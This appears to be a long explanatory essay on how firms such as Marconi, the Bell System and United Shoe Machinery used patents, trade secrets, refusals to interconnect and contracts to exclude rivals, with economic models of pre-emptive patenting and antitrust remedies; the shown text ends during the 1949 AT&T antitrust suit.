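# How firms have used patents, trade secrets and standards to shut out technological rivals, and whether AI firms could do the same

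## How patents, secrets and standards keep rivals out

A firm that leads in a new technology can keep its lead by making a better or cheaper product. It can also make it hard for rivals to enter the market, using tools such as patents, trade secrets, contracts and control over how products connect. Marconi did this in wireless telegraphy, the Bell System in telephones, RCA in radio, IBM in computers, Xerox in photocopying and the British firm Pilkington in glassmaking. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm denies rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, and the leading AI laboratories now hold strong positions, and it is an open question whether the same tools could make those positions permanent.

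### What a patent forbids and discloses

A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. A government grants it in return for publication of how the invention works. The U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* also gives patent owners the right to block imports of the invention and of goods made abroad by a patented process.

A patent gives its owner only the right to stop others from using an invention. The owner may be unable to make the invention without infringing somebody else's patent, as *Patents, industry control, and the rise of the giant American corporation* (Scott and Spadavecchia, 2023) points out. The owner also has no duty to use the invention. *The Emergence of Classical American Patent Law* (Hovenkamp) traces this to a shift that began in the 1830s, as American courts and legislatures came to treat patents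 as plain property and owners gained the power to keep patented technology off the market.

American patents used to last 17 years from the day they were granted. Those applied for since June 1995 last 20 years from filing, with extra days if the patent office is slow, and patents that straddled the change got whichever term was longer. The new starting point matters more than the three extra years. Under the old rule, delay didn't shorten an applicant's patent, because the 17 years began only at grant. Witnesses told a committee of the House of Representatives in 1912 that firms left broad applications pending while other people developed the field, then collected royalties from them. Scott and Spadavecchia, who draw on those hearings, report that a wealthy firm could control a single invention for 20, 30 or even 40 years. The committee wanted to count the term from the application, a change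 Congress made in 1994.

In exchange for a patent, the applicant must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it. Rivals can read the description straight away and look for a way round the patent, and they can copy the invention when the term ends. The invention must also be new and non-obvious, so a firm can inexpensively stop others from patenting its findings by publishing them first. The legal article *Publish or Perish* discusses this tactic, known as pre-emptive publication.

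The protection these methods give varies a good deal. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the economics of innovation, cites several studies in which patents gave no substantial protection in many industries, because competitors invented around them or infringed them. Even a weak patent can help a rich firm keep rivals out, though, since its boundaries are often vague and a lawsuit is expensive.

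### Trade secrets and the two ways round them

Under the U.S. Code, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has some economic value because other people don't know it. The owner doesn't have to file or publish anything, and the protection has no expiry date.

Trade secret protection is narrower than a patent's. It protects against theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but the U.S. Code (2021) expressly allows a rival to discover the same thing independently or to reverse engineer it, which means working out how a product functions by studying the product itself. All state trade secret laws also permit reverse engineering, even when the maker used secret information to build the item, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*,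 a model jury instruction, excludes the personal skills and talents that employees develop at work, so an engineer who changes jobs may lawfully take those along.

Secrecy suits a factory process better than a product sold in shops. Pilkington's experience after its patents expired helps to show how fast such secrets leak. Secrecy also suits inventors who cannot afford lawyers. The chemist Leo Baekeland told the 1912 committee that inventors without the money to defend a patent should not take one out. He had made his photographic paper, Velox, in secret, and later sold the business to a large corporation on his terms.

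A secret is harder to sell than a patent because the buyer may stop paying once it has learned the method. Gilbert describes one remedy, from a 1994 model by Anton and Yao, in which the inventor threatens to teach the method to the buyer's competitors.

### Interfaces and network effects

An interface is the set of rules by which two products connect or exchange messages, such as the shape of a plug, a signal format or a set of software commands. A proprietary standard is an interface that many users depend on and one firm controls. That firm can exclude rivals without a patent. It can keep the rules secret, refuse to connect a competitor's product, or change the rules in the next version, so that a rival who has worked out the old ones must start again.

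This control is valuable because of network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) is the standard early treatment. Suppose two telephone networks, one with 90 subscribers and one with 10, do not connect. A newcomer will probably join the large one, even if its calls cost more, because it reaches more people. If the networks connect, each subscriber of the small one gains 90 contacts, while each subscriber of the large one gains only 10. The large network's owner would lose its main advantage and get little in return, so it has a reason to refuse to connect.

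The effect also works indirectly. Katz and Shapiro's *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994) covers products that people use together, such as hardware and software, where a popular machine attracts more programs and the programs attract more buyers. A newcomer with an incompatible machine then has to compete with both the popular machine and all its programs. Living Economics, a teaching site that summarises the article, adds that the IBM PC still displaced an established system called CP/M, apparently because buyers expected anything with IBM's reputation behind it to succeed. Expectations can therefore help a newcomer if it is already well known or wealthy.

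### How firms widened these tools

A patent covers a single invention, but the firms that Scott and Spadavecchia studied gained control of whole industries by combining patents with purchases, agreements and contracts.

The simplest method was to buy other companies. United Shoe Machinery, formed in 1899 by a merger of the main American makers of shoemaking machines, had bought 37 more companies by 1911, mainly for their patents. It also made the sellers promise it any shoe machinery they later invented. By then it and its subsidiaries reportedly controlled 98 per cent of national output. When its basic patents expired, it relied on patents for improvements. Other firms did the same, and witnesses in 1912 called the practice "locking up".

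Firms that could not buy each other out could instead share their patents through cross-licences or patent pools. In a cross-licence, two patent owners let each other use their patents. In a pool, several owners combine their patents and decide together who may use them. A pool can end a deadlock in which each firm's patents block the others, as happened in the American aircraft industry during the First World War. It can also leave inventors with nobody to sell to. General Electric and Westinghouse ran a joint Board of Patent Control from 1896 to 1911, under which neither could take a licence without offering the other the same terms. H. Ward Leonard, an inventor who had worked for Thomas Edison, said the board held more than 7,000 patents and estimated that the two firms controlled 80 per cent of electric-power machines. He had a grievance, so his estimate needs some caution.

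In 1924 Owens, the largest glass bottle maker, exchanged licences with Hartford, which held the patents on a cheaper machine. The deal gave Owens a veto over which competitors could use Hartford's machines. By 1938 the two firms owned or licensed about 96 per cent of American glass container production. The number of independent glassware companies fell from 155 in 1904 to 40 in 1937. Mechanisation alone would have closed some of them, since automatic machines cut labour costs by around 90 per cent or more compared with hand production. But Hartford's president said openly that "price-cutters" would get no licence, and Hartford's return on operating profits rose from 4 per cent in 1932 to 68 per cent in 1937.

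A firm that leased out its machines kept control it would have lost by selling them. A buyer can resell a machine, take it apart or run it beside a competitor's. United Shoe Machinery's 17-year leases forbade shoe factories to use anybody else's machines, and if a factory broke the terms of one lease, the company could withdraw every machine. A rival with one excellent machine therefore had no customers, because a factory that used it would have had to replace all its other equipment at once. Thomas Plant, a shoe manufacturer, replaced all of his in 1910 with a complete range of his own design. United Shoe allegedly pressed the banks to refuse him credit, and he sold out to the company for $6 million.

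Patent owners also attached conditions to machines they sold. The A. B. Dick Company sold its mimeograph, an office copying machine, on the condition that customers use only its ink and paper. The Supreme Court upheld the condition in 1912 but overruled that decision five years later.

Even an invalid patent could keep rivals out. The washing-machine maker Maytag and its partners claimed the exclusive right to a type of swinging wringer and threatened competitors and the shops that sold their machines. Licensed manufacturers made 25 per cent of powered washing machines in 1920 and 85 per cent in 1922, after Maytag's group had merged its patent pool with a rival one. One firm, Syracuse, ignored the threats and promised to cover its retailers' losses, and Maytag never sued it. The courts did not declare Maytag's claim invalid until 1939. By then Maytag's machines had hardly changed in 17 years,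 and it had stopped at least one licensee from using the wringer on a new design.

### When it pays to buy a patent only to block

Excluding rivals costs money, but in 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that it is often worth the cost to a monopolist. In their model, which Gilbert restates, a monopolist and one would-be entrant compete for the patent on a new technology. The firm that spends more on research is certain to get the patent, so the race works like an auction. Suppose the profits are as follows.

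| Who gets the patent | Monopolist earns | Entrant earns | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monopolist | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The entrant | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The entrant would gain 30 from the patent, so it will bid at most 30. The monopolist's profit would fall from 100 to 40 if the entrant got the patent, so it will bid up to 60. The monopolist wins by paying slightly more than 30 and keeps nearly 70, rather than the 40 it would earn after entry. More generally, if *M* is the monopoly profit, and *D*ₘ and *D*ₑ are what the monopolist and the entrant earn once they compete, the monopolist outbids the entrant whenever *M* − *D*ₘ > *D*ₑ, or equivalently *M* > *D*ₘ + *D*ₑ. This condition usually holds because competition usually lowers prices and shrinks the industry's total profit, here from 100 to 70. The monopolist may buy the patent without ever using the invention, because owning it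 prevents the loss from entry.

The argument fails if an entrant has other ways into the market. Suppose it could use any of three separate technologies, and the monopolist must pay 30 to block each one. Blocking all three would cost 90 and leave the monopolist with 10 of its profit of 100, whereas letting the entrant in would leave it with 40. With two technologies, blocking both would cost 60, and the monopolist would only break even compared with allowing entry. Blocking some technologies but leaving one open would waste money, because a single entrant is enough to cut the monopolist's profit to 40. A firm can try to close many routes at once with a patent thicket, a mass of overlapping patents that an entrant must license, avoid or defeat in court. Xerox did this with copiers until a 1975 order made it license its patents.

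Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the model tacitly assumes the winner cannot sell the patent. In the example, the patent is worth 30 to the entrant and 60 to the monopolist, so an entrant that wins it can sell it for, say, 45 and leave both better off. An entrant that foresees the sale will race harder. Salant shows that if the entrant is also the better researcher, it always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting never happens. Customers still face a monopoly afterwards, but it may belong to the newcomer rather than the incumbent, since the entrant could instead buy the incumbent's patent.

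The monopolist's edge also depends on the size of the invention. Kenneth Arrow called an innovation drastic when it is so good that the old technology no longer limits what its owner can charge. If a drastic invention would earn 150 for whoever holds it and leave the loser with nothing, both firms will bid 150 and the monopolist has no edge. Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 model replaced the auction with a race, in which spending more improves a firm's chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. A monopolist that already earns 100 gains only 50 from inventing something worth 150, as long as no rival looks close, while an outsider gains the full 150. In this model, the monopolist therefore spends less and is more likely to lose. Gilbert adds that the monopolist can regain its edge when the new technology is only a modest improvement, and that it is easy to construct examples in which it outspends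 the entrant by more than two to one.

A head start in research may or may not keep a firm ahead. If experience accumulates and discovery is certain once it reaches some threshold, the leader can always stay in front and the follower does best to give up. Gilbert compares this to a sailing race in which the leading boat only has to block the wind. But in simulations that Ulrich Doraszelski published in 2003, where discovery stays uncertain, the leader may spend less and rely on what it has already learned, while the follower spends more and catches up. All these results depend on assumptions about uncertainty and the number of ways a rival can enter, and both are hardest to judge in an industry's early years.

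### What antitrust law forbids, and its remedies

Patent law protects inventors from competition to give them a reason to invent, while antitrust law limits what a monopolist may do to keep its monopoly. Carlton and Gertner (2003), in *Intellectual Property, Antitrust, and Strategic Behavior*, call this a fundamental tension. In the United States, neither having a monopoly nor charging high prices is illegal in itself. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a firm violates the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, only if it gains or keeps a monopoly by unreasonable methods, and courts consider whether the conduct has a legitimate business reason. An FTC fact sheet lists suspect methods, including exclusive supply or purchase agreements, refusals to deal, pricing below cost, and tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. The FTC treats agreements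 between competitors, which can include patent pools, as a separate category.

For a long time, a patent licence gave firms some protection from antitrust rules. Scott and Spadavecchia describe how makers of gypsum board disguised a price-fixing arrangement as patent licences in the late 1920s. The price of the patented board rose from $14 to $20, and the scheme had run for about 20 years when the courts found it illegal. The American rules on cooperation between rivals are again unsettled. The two federal antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines, and in early 2026 they asked for comments on what topics new guidance should cover, such as joint licensing (DLA Piper, 2026).

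European law goes further on refusals to connect. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million for refusing to make Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, work with an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that such a refusal can be an abuse of a dominant position even if the app can survive without the platform, provided the firm built the platform for outsiders to use. The firm may refuse if connection would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the connection within a reasonable time, and may charge for it. Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the authority's decision, as Conventus Law reported.

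Many antitrust cases end in a consent decree, a court or agency order that settles the case on terms the firm accepts, usually without admitting guilt. The terms can include compulsory licensing, which requires a patent owner to let others use its patents for free or for a capped fee. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) studies the Bell System's 1956 decree, which required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties. Economists judge such orders partly by follow-on innovation, meaning new inventions that build on an earlier one. They often measure it by counting the later patents that cite the original patent.

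Remedies tend to come late. The government first sued United Shoe Machinery in 1911 and lost. It sued again in 1915 and won, but the company didn't introduce its new leases until November 1922, 23 years after the merger. A compulsory licence also covers only what is in the patent. Gilbert notes that some technologies require lengthy teaching from somebody who already knows how to use them, so a competitor can hold a licence and still be unable to make the technology work.

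## Marconi's refusal to exchange messages with rival wireless sets

In July 1897 the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi founded a company in London to exploit his patents on wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code by radio waves instead of along a wire. Telegraph cables already linked many countries, so the best early customers were ships, which couldn't reach anyone once they were out of sight of land. The company wanted this market for itself. It had its patents, but for about ten years it relied mainly on refusing to let its stations exchange messages with ships that used another maker's equipment.

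### Rented sets and exclusive contracts

By 1903 Marconi's company had built shore stations and fitted many merchant ships with wireless. According to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, ship owners had to rent the sets, and Marconi's staff operated them and were allowed to answer a rival's set only in an emergency. Renting gave the company the kind of control that United Shoe Machinery had over its leased machines. A captain who owned his set and employed the operator could have exchanged messages with anyone in range.

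Marconi's company used contracts to extend the rule to stations it didn't run. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had stations around the world that gathered news of shipping. In 1903 the German government complained that Lloyd's had agreed to use only Marconi's system and to ignore ships that used any other, as the minutes of an international meeting record (*Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903)). US Navy officials were already discussing this arrangement in April 1902.

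Two governments also made long-term agreements with the company. In January 1903 the Italian posts ministry gave Marconi a 14-year monopoly (Baker, 1972, *A History of the Marconi Company*). In July the British Admiralty signed an 11-year contract for £5,000 a year plus other payments. The contract ruled out exchanging messages with other systems except in an emergency or a war, according to *Beyond Marconi* (Bruton, 2012), a thesis based on British government and company archives.

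### Why a ship owner chose Marconi

Suppose a shipping line can rent a Marconi set for £100 a year or an equally good rival set for £60. Its route has ten shore stations, eight of them tied to Marconi, and passes 20 other ships with wireless, 16 of them with Marconi sets. The Marconi set will reach eight stations and 16 ships, while the rival set will reach at most two stations and four ships, so the owner pays the extra £40. The next owner to choose finds 17 ships with Marconi sets instead of 16, and the rival has lost rent that might have helped pay for new stations. If all stations and ships had to exchange messages with each other, whichever sets they used, either set would reach all of them and the owner would rent the cheaper one.

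The American market was similar. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, names the American De Forest Company as Marconi's only serious competitor in the United States. De Forest leased its sets for far less than Marconi did, yet nearly all its customers were ships that stayed near the American coast. Marconi's refusal does not fully explain this. De Forest's promoter, Abraham White, was more interested in selling shares than in sending telegrams, and he built some stations too far apart to reach each other.

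Marconi's company did much worse with navies, which had less need of its shore stations because they could build their own. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903) surveyed what each government was buying. The Russian navy used a French-made system, the German navy used German sets, and France divided its orders between two French makers. The US Navy tested six makes and ordered 45 more sets of the German Slaby-Arco type. Marconi had declined to take part in the American trials, and would sell equipment only with a 14-year royalty or at a higher price that included one. Only Britain, Italy and Canada had paid for its patents before any court had tested them. National loyalty explains some of these choices, but they suggest that Marconi's equipment alone wasn't good enough to win the market.

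The company had a reasonable argument for its policy. As Baker puts the case, it was the only firm with a complete ship-to-shore service, and open access would have let its rivals use stations that they did nothing to maintain. But a fee could have solved that problem. In 1903, John Lamb of the British Post Office proposed charging more for each message exchanged with a ship that carried a different system. A fee would have paid for the stations and left ship owners free to choose their equipment, but unlike the refusal, it would not have protected Marconi's sets from competition.

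### The *Deutschland* incident of 1902

Early in 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, visited the United States. He sailed out on a ship with a Marconi set and came home on the *Deutschland*, which carried Slaby-Arco equipment. On the return voyage the ship had trouble communicating with Marconi's stations, though accounts of what happened differ.

Howeth writes that the station at Nantucket, off Massachusetts, refused to accept the prince's message of thanks to President Roosevelt. In Waterbury's version, a station on the Isle of Wight began an exchange and broke it off when it found that the ship had a rival's apparatus. Baker, who worked for the Marconi company, says that its stations had special orders to answer because of the royal passenger, and that the ship's set had probably broken down. Bruton thinks the German side most likely sent the messages to provoke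 a refusal. Nobody can now settle which account is right, but even Baker confirms that the company discouraged contact with other makers' sets except when a ship was in distress.

The German government used the incident over the prince's telegram to call for an international agreement, but it was also worried about British control of communications. British firms already dominated the world's submarine cables, and Francis Barber, an American naval officer, reported that the Germans were "wild" at the prospect of a second British monopoly. When the emperor met Marconi in Rome in 1903, he told Marconi that he felt no personal animosity but added, "I do object to the policy of your Company."

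### Berlin, 1903

Delegates from Germany, Austria, Hungary, France, Russia, Spain, Italy, Britain and the United States met in Berlin on 4 August 1903. Reinhold Sydow, who chaired the meeting for Germany, said that one aim was to prevent a single system from gaining a monopoly. The resulting draft required coast stations to exchange telegrams with every ship, "without distinction as to the systems of wireless telegraphy" on board. It also required governments to publish the technical information that ships and coast stations needed to communicate. Seven delegations agreed to recommend the draft, while Britain and Italy entered reservations.

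Italy objected largely because its contracts with Marconi obliged it to keep details of the equipment secret. One of its delegates, Lieutenant Luigi Solari, also argued that communication between different systems would always be unreliable, because receivers differed in sensitivity and in how their makers tuned them. He added that ships with the longest range would crowd out the others. He proposed that everybody adopt the best single system for the time being. He praised Marconi's long-distance results but denied having any fixed preference. Bruton describes him as a long-standing friend and colleague of Marconi's. The head of the French delegation replied that the different systems did work well together.

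Britain's Post Office had a monopoly on telegraphs at home, but not on wireless messages to ships beyond territorial waters, so any company could set up a coast station without a licence. The government needed a new law before it could impose conditions, and Lamb doubted that Parliament would pass one that harmed a firm already in business. Bruton argues that these legal problems, along with the Admiralty's worries about secrecy, mattered more to the delegates than any wish to help Marconi.

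The company was still counting on its contracts. The Admiralty had signed its agreement on 24 July, 11 days before the conference opened. Henry Cuthbert Hall, the company's managing director, wrote to Marconi in September that the agreement put the government "in a very awkward position". Ministers would have to support the company, or at least refuse to restrict it, or else undermine their own navy's agreement. An exclusive contract with a government could thus bring in money and also give that government a reason to oppose regulation.

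### Berlin, 1906

The full conference took place in October 1906, after Britain had asked for delays and Russia had fought a war with Japan. In the meantime Parliament had passed the Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904, which required stations in Britain to have a licence. The conference didn't admit private companies, so Hall persuaded Montenegro to appoint him as its only delegate.

Article 3 of the new treaty said that ship and shore stations were "bound to exchange radiograms without distinction of the radio system adopted by such stations". The American delegates answered the technical objection by saying that the US Navy was using eight different systems on its ships and coast stations and was satisfied with the results. They added that stations of different makes could work side by side, and that neighbouring stations of the same make sometimes interfered with each other.

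To get the article adopted, the conference accommodated countries with Marconi contracts by letting any government exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same area that served everybody. Howeth lists 17 countries that formally gave up this right, including Germany, the United States and Russia.

The fight over messages between ships was harder. In 1903 the Americans had thought a rule requiring ships to exchange messages would be unenforceable, but they now complained that Marconi operators had withheld help. In one case, the operator on a steamer with Marconi equipment refused to give information to a government vessel looking for an abandoned ship that could sink others. The chief British delegate told the Americans that his side would fight them "tooth and nail". Italy's delegates admitted that they favoured the proposal but couldn't vote for it because of their contracts.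 Britain offered to accept the duty only for messages about saving life and property. The conference adopted the full rule in a separate agreement. Of the 30 countries present, 21 signed it, but Britain and Italy did not.

Britain also proposed a surcharge on messages from rival systems, much as Lamb had suggested in 1903, but the proposal was heavily defeated. The Americans saw it as a way to make other countries help pay any compensation Britain might owe Marconi. According to Howeth, who drew on the American delegates' letters, the British opposed open exchange altogether. Bruton's archival research shows that the British government was divided. The Post Office wanted open exchange and the Admiralty resisted it, but two weeks before the conference they agreed to support it for all but military stations.

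### How the refusal ended

In 1907 a committee of British MPs considered whether Britain should ratify the treaty. Hall told them that a Marconi monopoly would be good for the country. Captain Inglefield, the secretary of Lloyd's, said that its strict contract with Marconi was causing it problems, and he supported ratification. So did Owen Philipps, who ran the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which meant that part of Marconi's own network had turned against the policy. Even so, the committee approved its report by only five votes to four. It recommended compensating Marconi for three years after the treaty came into force, and the government decided to ratify.

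The treaty took effect in July 1908. Hall had left the company in March, after Marconi blamed him for the failed campaign against the treaty and for the firm's poor finances. The refusal had hurt competitors without making Marconi rich. Howeth notes that most of the Marconi companies ran at a loss for almost a decade.

The United States had pressed hardest for the treaty but failed to ratify it in 1908. John Griggs, a former US attorney general who was by then president of Marconi's American company, told a Senate committee that compulsory exchange would take the company's property and give others the use of it. The National Electric Signaling Company, a competitor with valuable patents, took his side. The senators shelved the treaty, but according to a trade journal they intended to revive it if the wireless companies refused distress calls or would not cooperate. Congress later imposed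 much the same duty through the Wireless Ship Act of 1910, which required large ocean-going passenger steamers to carry wireless sets that could exchange messages with those of other makers (Kruse, 2002, *From Free Privilege to Regulation*).

A conference in London in 1912 completed the change. Bruton describes it as the point when countries recognised and enforced the free exchange of messages without qualification, both between ships and between ship and shore.

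Delegates wrote the original rules more than five years before the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, so the disaster cannot explain them, although popular histories of wireless tend to skip these conferences and go straight to the sinking. The Oxford museum credits wireless with saving 712 people from the ship, while 1,517 died. It links the disaster to a separate conference on safety at sea, where 16 nations agreed on 74 articles in January 1914, some of them about the use of wireless.

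### What the patents added

The company's patents served partly as an excuse for the refusal. The company argued that many rival sets infringed its patents, and that exchanging messages with them would ruin its chances of suing their makers later. The British government's law officers advised that voluntary exchange could weaken a lawsuit, but that exchange imposed by the government as a condition of a licence would not, provided the company sued without undue delay.

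The company's patents were of limited direct use against rivals in these years. Bruton reports that by 1903 it had often threatened to sue over them, with some effect, but had not yet done so. Baker says that it owned most of the important patents and that German equipment resembled its own closely enough that it might have had grounds to sue. The company could not risk suing abroad, although it did take the American inventor Lee de Forest to court in New York. That case kept Marconi away from the engineering work he preferred.

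Winning such a case didn't guarantee that the copying would stop or that the inventor would be paid, either. Reginald Fessenden, whose patents belonged to National Electric Signaling, sued the De Forest company over a receiver he had invented and won in 1905. Kruse found that the US Navy, which had bought thousands of De Forest's copies, encouraged De Forest to keep making them. When Fessenden obtained further court orders, De Forest's backers dissolved the company and moved its assets to a new one, and Fessenden was never paid for the invention.

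Marconi's claims were also more open to challenge than Fessenden's, particularly on tuning. Early transmitters spread their signal over such a wide range of wavelengths that two stations within reach of the same receiver drowned each other out. Tuning the transmitter and receiver to the same wavelength let an operator pick out one station. Marconi patented several improvements to his circuits, but the British physicist Oliver Lodge had demonstrated the principle of tuning in 1889, and Baker accepts that Marconi's work on it owed Lodge a great deal. Lodge applied for patents after Marconi made broad claims to have invented wireless. The Marconi company eventually sued the US government for damages. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, a lower court had upheld Lodge's tuning patent, and nobody contested it.

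Marconi's refusal to connect with rival sets probably did more than its patents to win merchant ships. Refusing was cheap and immediate because an operator only had to leave a call unanswered, whereas enforcing a patent took slow, expensive lawsuits in one country after another. But governments could also stop the refusal more easily. A single treaty clause could require every coast station in the signing countries to exchange messages with rival sets, but the treaties didn't require Marconi to license its inventions. The patents therefore outlasted the refusal. Howeth writes that infringement suits troubled the radio companies for years after 1905, and Marconi's American business survived until its sale in 1919 to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

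## The Bell System's telephone patents, their expiry and the 1956 decree

Patents gave the company that later became the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) a near-monopoly of the American telephone business from 1879 until 1893. When the patents expired, the company turned to refusing connections, a tactic that Marconi's company relied on more than its own patents. AT&T headed a group of firms that became the Bell System.

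### A patent on every possible telephone

Alexander Graham Bell, who taught speech at Boston University, had not yet sent a word over a wire when his lawyer filed the patent application on 14 February 1876. The application was called "Improvement in Telegraphy" and did not contain the word "telephone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*. The patent office granted it three weeks later.

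Inventors in the 1860s tried to send sound with equipment much like a telegraph's, in which a vibrating membrane switched a current on and off. The pulses could carry a note's pitch but not its loudness or tone, so they could not carry speech. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, explains that Bell's main insight was to keep the current flowing and make its strength rise and fall with the sound. At the receiving end, an electromagnet turned these changes back into vibrations of a thin diaphragm.

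The patent's claims, the numbered statements that define an invention, determined how much of this Bell owned. His first four claims described ways of producing and sending the varying current, while the fifth applied the method to "transmitting vocal or other sounds". Before the first telephone trial, in January 1879, Bell wanted to stress the varying current. His lawyer, Chauncey Smith, insisted on the fifth claim because he wanted to point to a practical achievement and avoid a long argument about electrical theory. The other side had come to court ready to prove that the varying current was already known, and was unprepared for a case based on the fifth claim.

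American judges at the time gave patents on breakthroughs a much wider scope than patents on improvements. They treated Bell's patent as a breakthrough and read its fifth claim as covering every kind of telephone. Courts in other countries did not, and Britain's leading electrical journal called the broad reading "a preposterous proposition".

In 1883 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled that Bell's patent covered a telephone designed by Amos Dolbear, a physics professor at Tufts. Dolbear's receiver had no magnet and worked by the changing electrical attraction between two plates. He conceded that Bell had come first but argued that the patent didn't cover a telephone built on another principle. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Horace Gray, American Bell Telephone Co. v. Dolbear (1883)*, the judge accepted that nobody could patent the mere idea of sending speech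 by electricity. But he held that Bell had patented a method, and that the patent was "not limited to a particular form of apparatus".

Pre-emptive patenting can be too expensive when a firm has to block several rival technologies. The Bell company could block every rival telephone with one patent, because every telephone that anyone then knew how to build had to vary a current to carry speech.

### The settlement with Western Union and the 600 lawsuits

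The company's first large competitor was Western Union, which ran the national telegraph network. Western Union had $40 million of capital, poles and wires in every state, and licences for telephone designs by Dolbear, Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray. The Bell company had about 3,000 telephones, mostly around Boston. Bell sued Western Union for infringement in 1878, and the two sides settled on 10 November 1879, before any court had ruled. Western Union agreed to leave the telephone business and hand over its exchanges in 55 cities. In return it received 20 per cent of Bell's telephone rental income, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

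The terms made sense for both firms. If they had continued the lawsuit, Western Union might have lost everything and Bell might have lost its patent. If they had competed, each would have had to cut its charges. Under the settlement, they shared the income of a monopoly, which came from the higher charges telephone users paid.

Other companies kept trying to enter. The Bell company counted 600 lawsuits in defence of its patents of 1876 and 1877, and by 1886 it had not lost one, according to American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal Telephone Patent*. The Supreme Court upheld both patents in 1888, rejecting, among other arguments, a claim that a man named Daniel Drawbaugh had invented the telephone earlier, according to the legal website Justia's summary of the ruling. The vote was four to three, so the monopoly could have ended five years sooner if one justice in the majority had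 voted the other way.

### Six thousand competitors

The two patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894. The company had hoped to extend its protection with a patent on Emile Berliner's telephone transmitter, having bought the rights to it. Berliner had applied in 1877, but the patent office did not grant the patent until 1891. Its 17-year term ran from the grant, so the delay pushed its expiry to 1908. The federal government sued to cancel the patent and accused the company of deliberately letting the application drag on. The Supreme Court refused to cancel it in 1897, but later rulings took away most of its value.

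Competitors began entering the market before those rulings. About 6,000 independent telephone companies started within a few years, many in towns Bell had not served, and they charged less than Bell. By 1904 they served more than two million customers and ran 6,150 exchanges, compared with Bell's 1,514. These figures, from Broadband Breakfast, understate Bell's strength because one exchange in a large city could serve as many people as dozens in villages.

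The country had 250,000 telephones when the monopoly ended and more than a million by 1899. It had three million five years later and seven million five years after that, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that blames the monopoly for the slow growth before 1894. Some of the later growth would probably have come anyway as equipment improved. Sweden, by comparison, had no patent law that could enforce a monopoly. L. M. Ericsson developed his own telephone there to compete with the Bell franchise, and by the 1890s Stockholm had more telephones per head than any other city in the world.

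### Refusing to connect the independents

After its patents expired, Bell still owned the main long-distance lines, and it refused to connect its network to the independents' exchanges. A shopkeeper who rented a telephone from an independent company could call others on that exchange, but not Bell's customers across the street or in the next city, so some businesses had to rent two telephones. Bell had less to gain from a connection than the independents did because its network was larger.

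Bell also bought independent companies, which had more reason to sell if they could not offer long-distance calls. In December 1913, while the Justice Department was pressing an antitrust case, AT&T vice-president Nathan Kingsbury sent the attorney general an offer that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T promised to sell its stake in Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies without official approval, and to carry the independents' calls on its long-distance lines.

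The commitment let Bell keep the companies it had already bought, and Bell remained dominant. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98 per cent of the facilities for long-distance calls and 85 per cent of those for local calls, according to the 2017 working paper version of Watzinger and colleagues' study of Bell's patents.

### Laboratory, factory and operating companies

By the middle of the century the Bell System, owned and managed by AT&T, carried out every stage of the business itself. Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925, did the research, Western Electric made the equipment, and the operating companies ran the local networks and bought all their equipment from Western Electric. Western Electric therefore made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment, and an outside manufacturer with a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to.

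Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers, or about 1 per cent of all the scientists and engineers in the United States. Its managers could not tell which branches of science would be useful for telephones, so they paid for work in many. This research led to the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, and to thousands of patents that had little to do with telephones.

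A 1934 investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. This doesn't prove that Bell was suppressing the rest, and Watzinger and colleagues attribute the large number of unused patents to the breadth of its research. But the government later accused Bell of using patents to block competitors. It alleged that Bell had threatened telephone companies with lawsuits to make them take licences, attached conditions that let it control equipment makers, and kept its vacuum-tube patents from the telegraph industry.

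Some evidence suggests that Bell also held back its own inventions. Its laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, but company documents indicate that managers kept it from the public because they feared people would make fewer calls. Schnitzer and Watzinger (2023), in *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*, give this as an example of a monopolist's reluctance to sell products that might replace its existing ones. They add that AT&T took seven decades to offer a telephone in any colour but black.

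### The 1949 lawsuit and the transistor licences

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T under the Sherman Act. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies, and to buy its equipment through competitive bidding. The department also asked the court to make Bell license all its patents at reasonable royalties.

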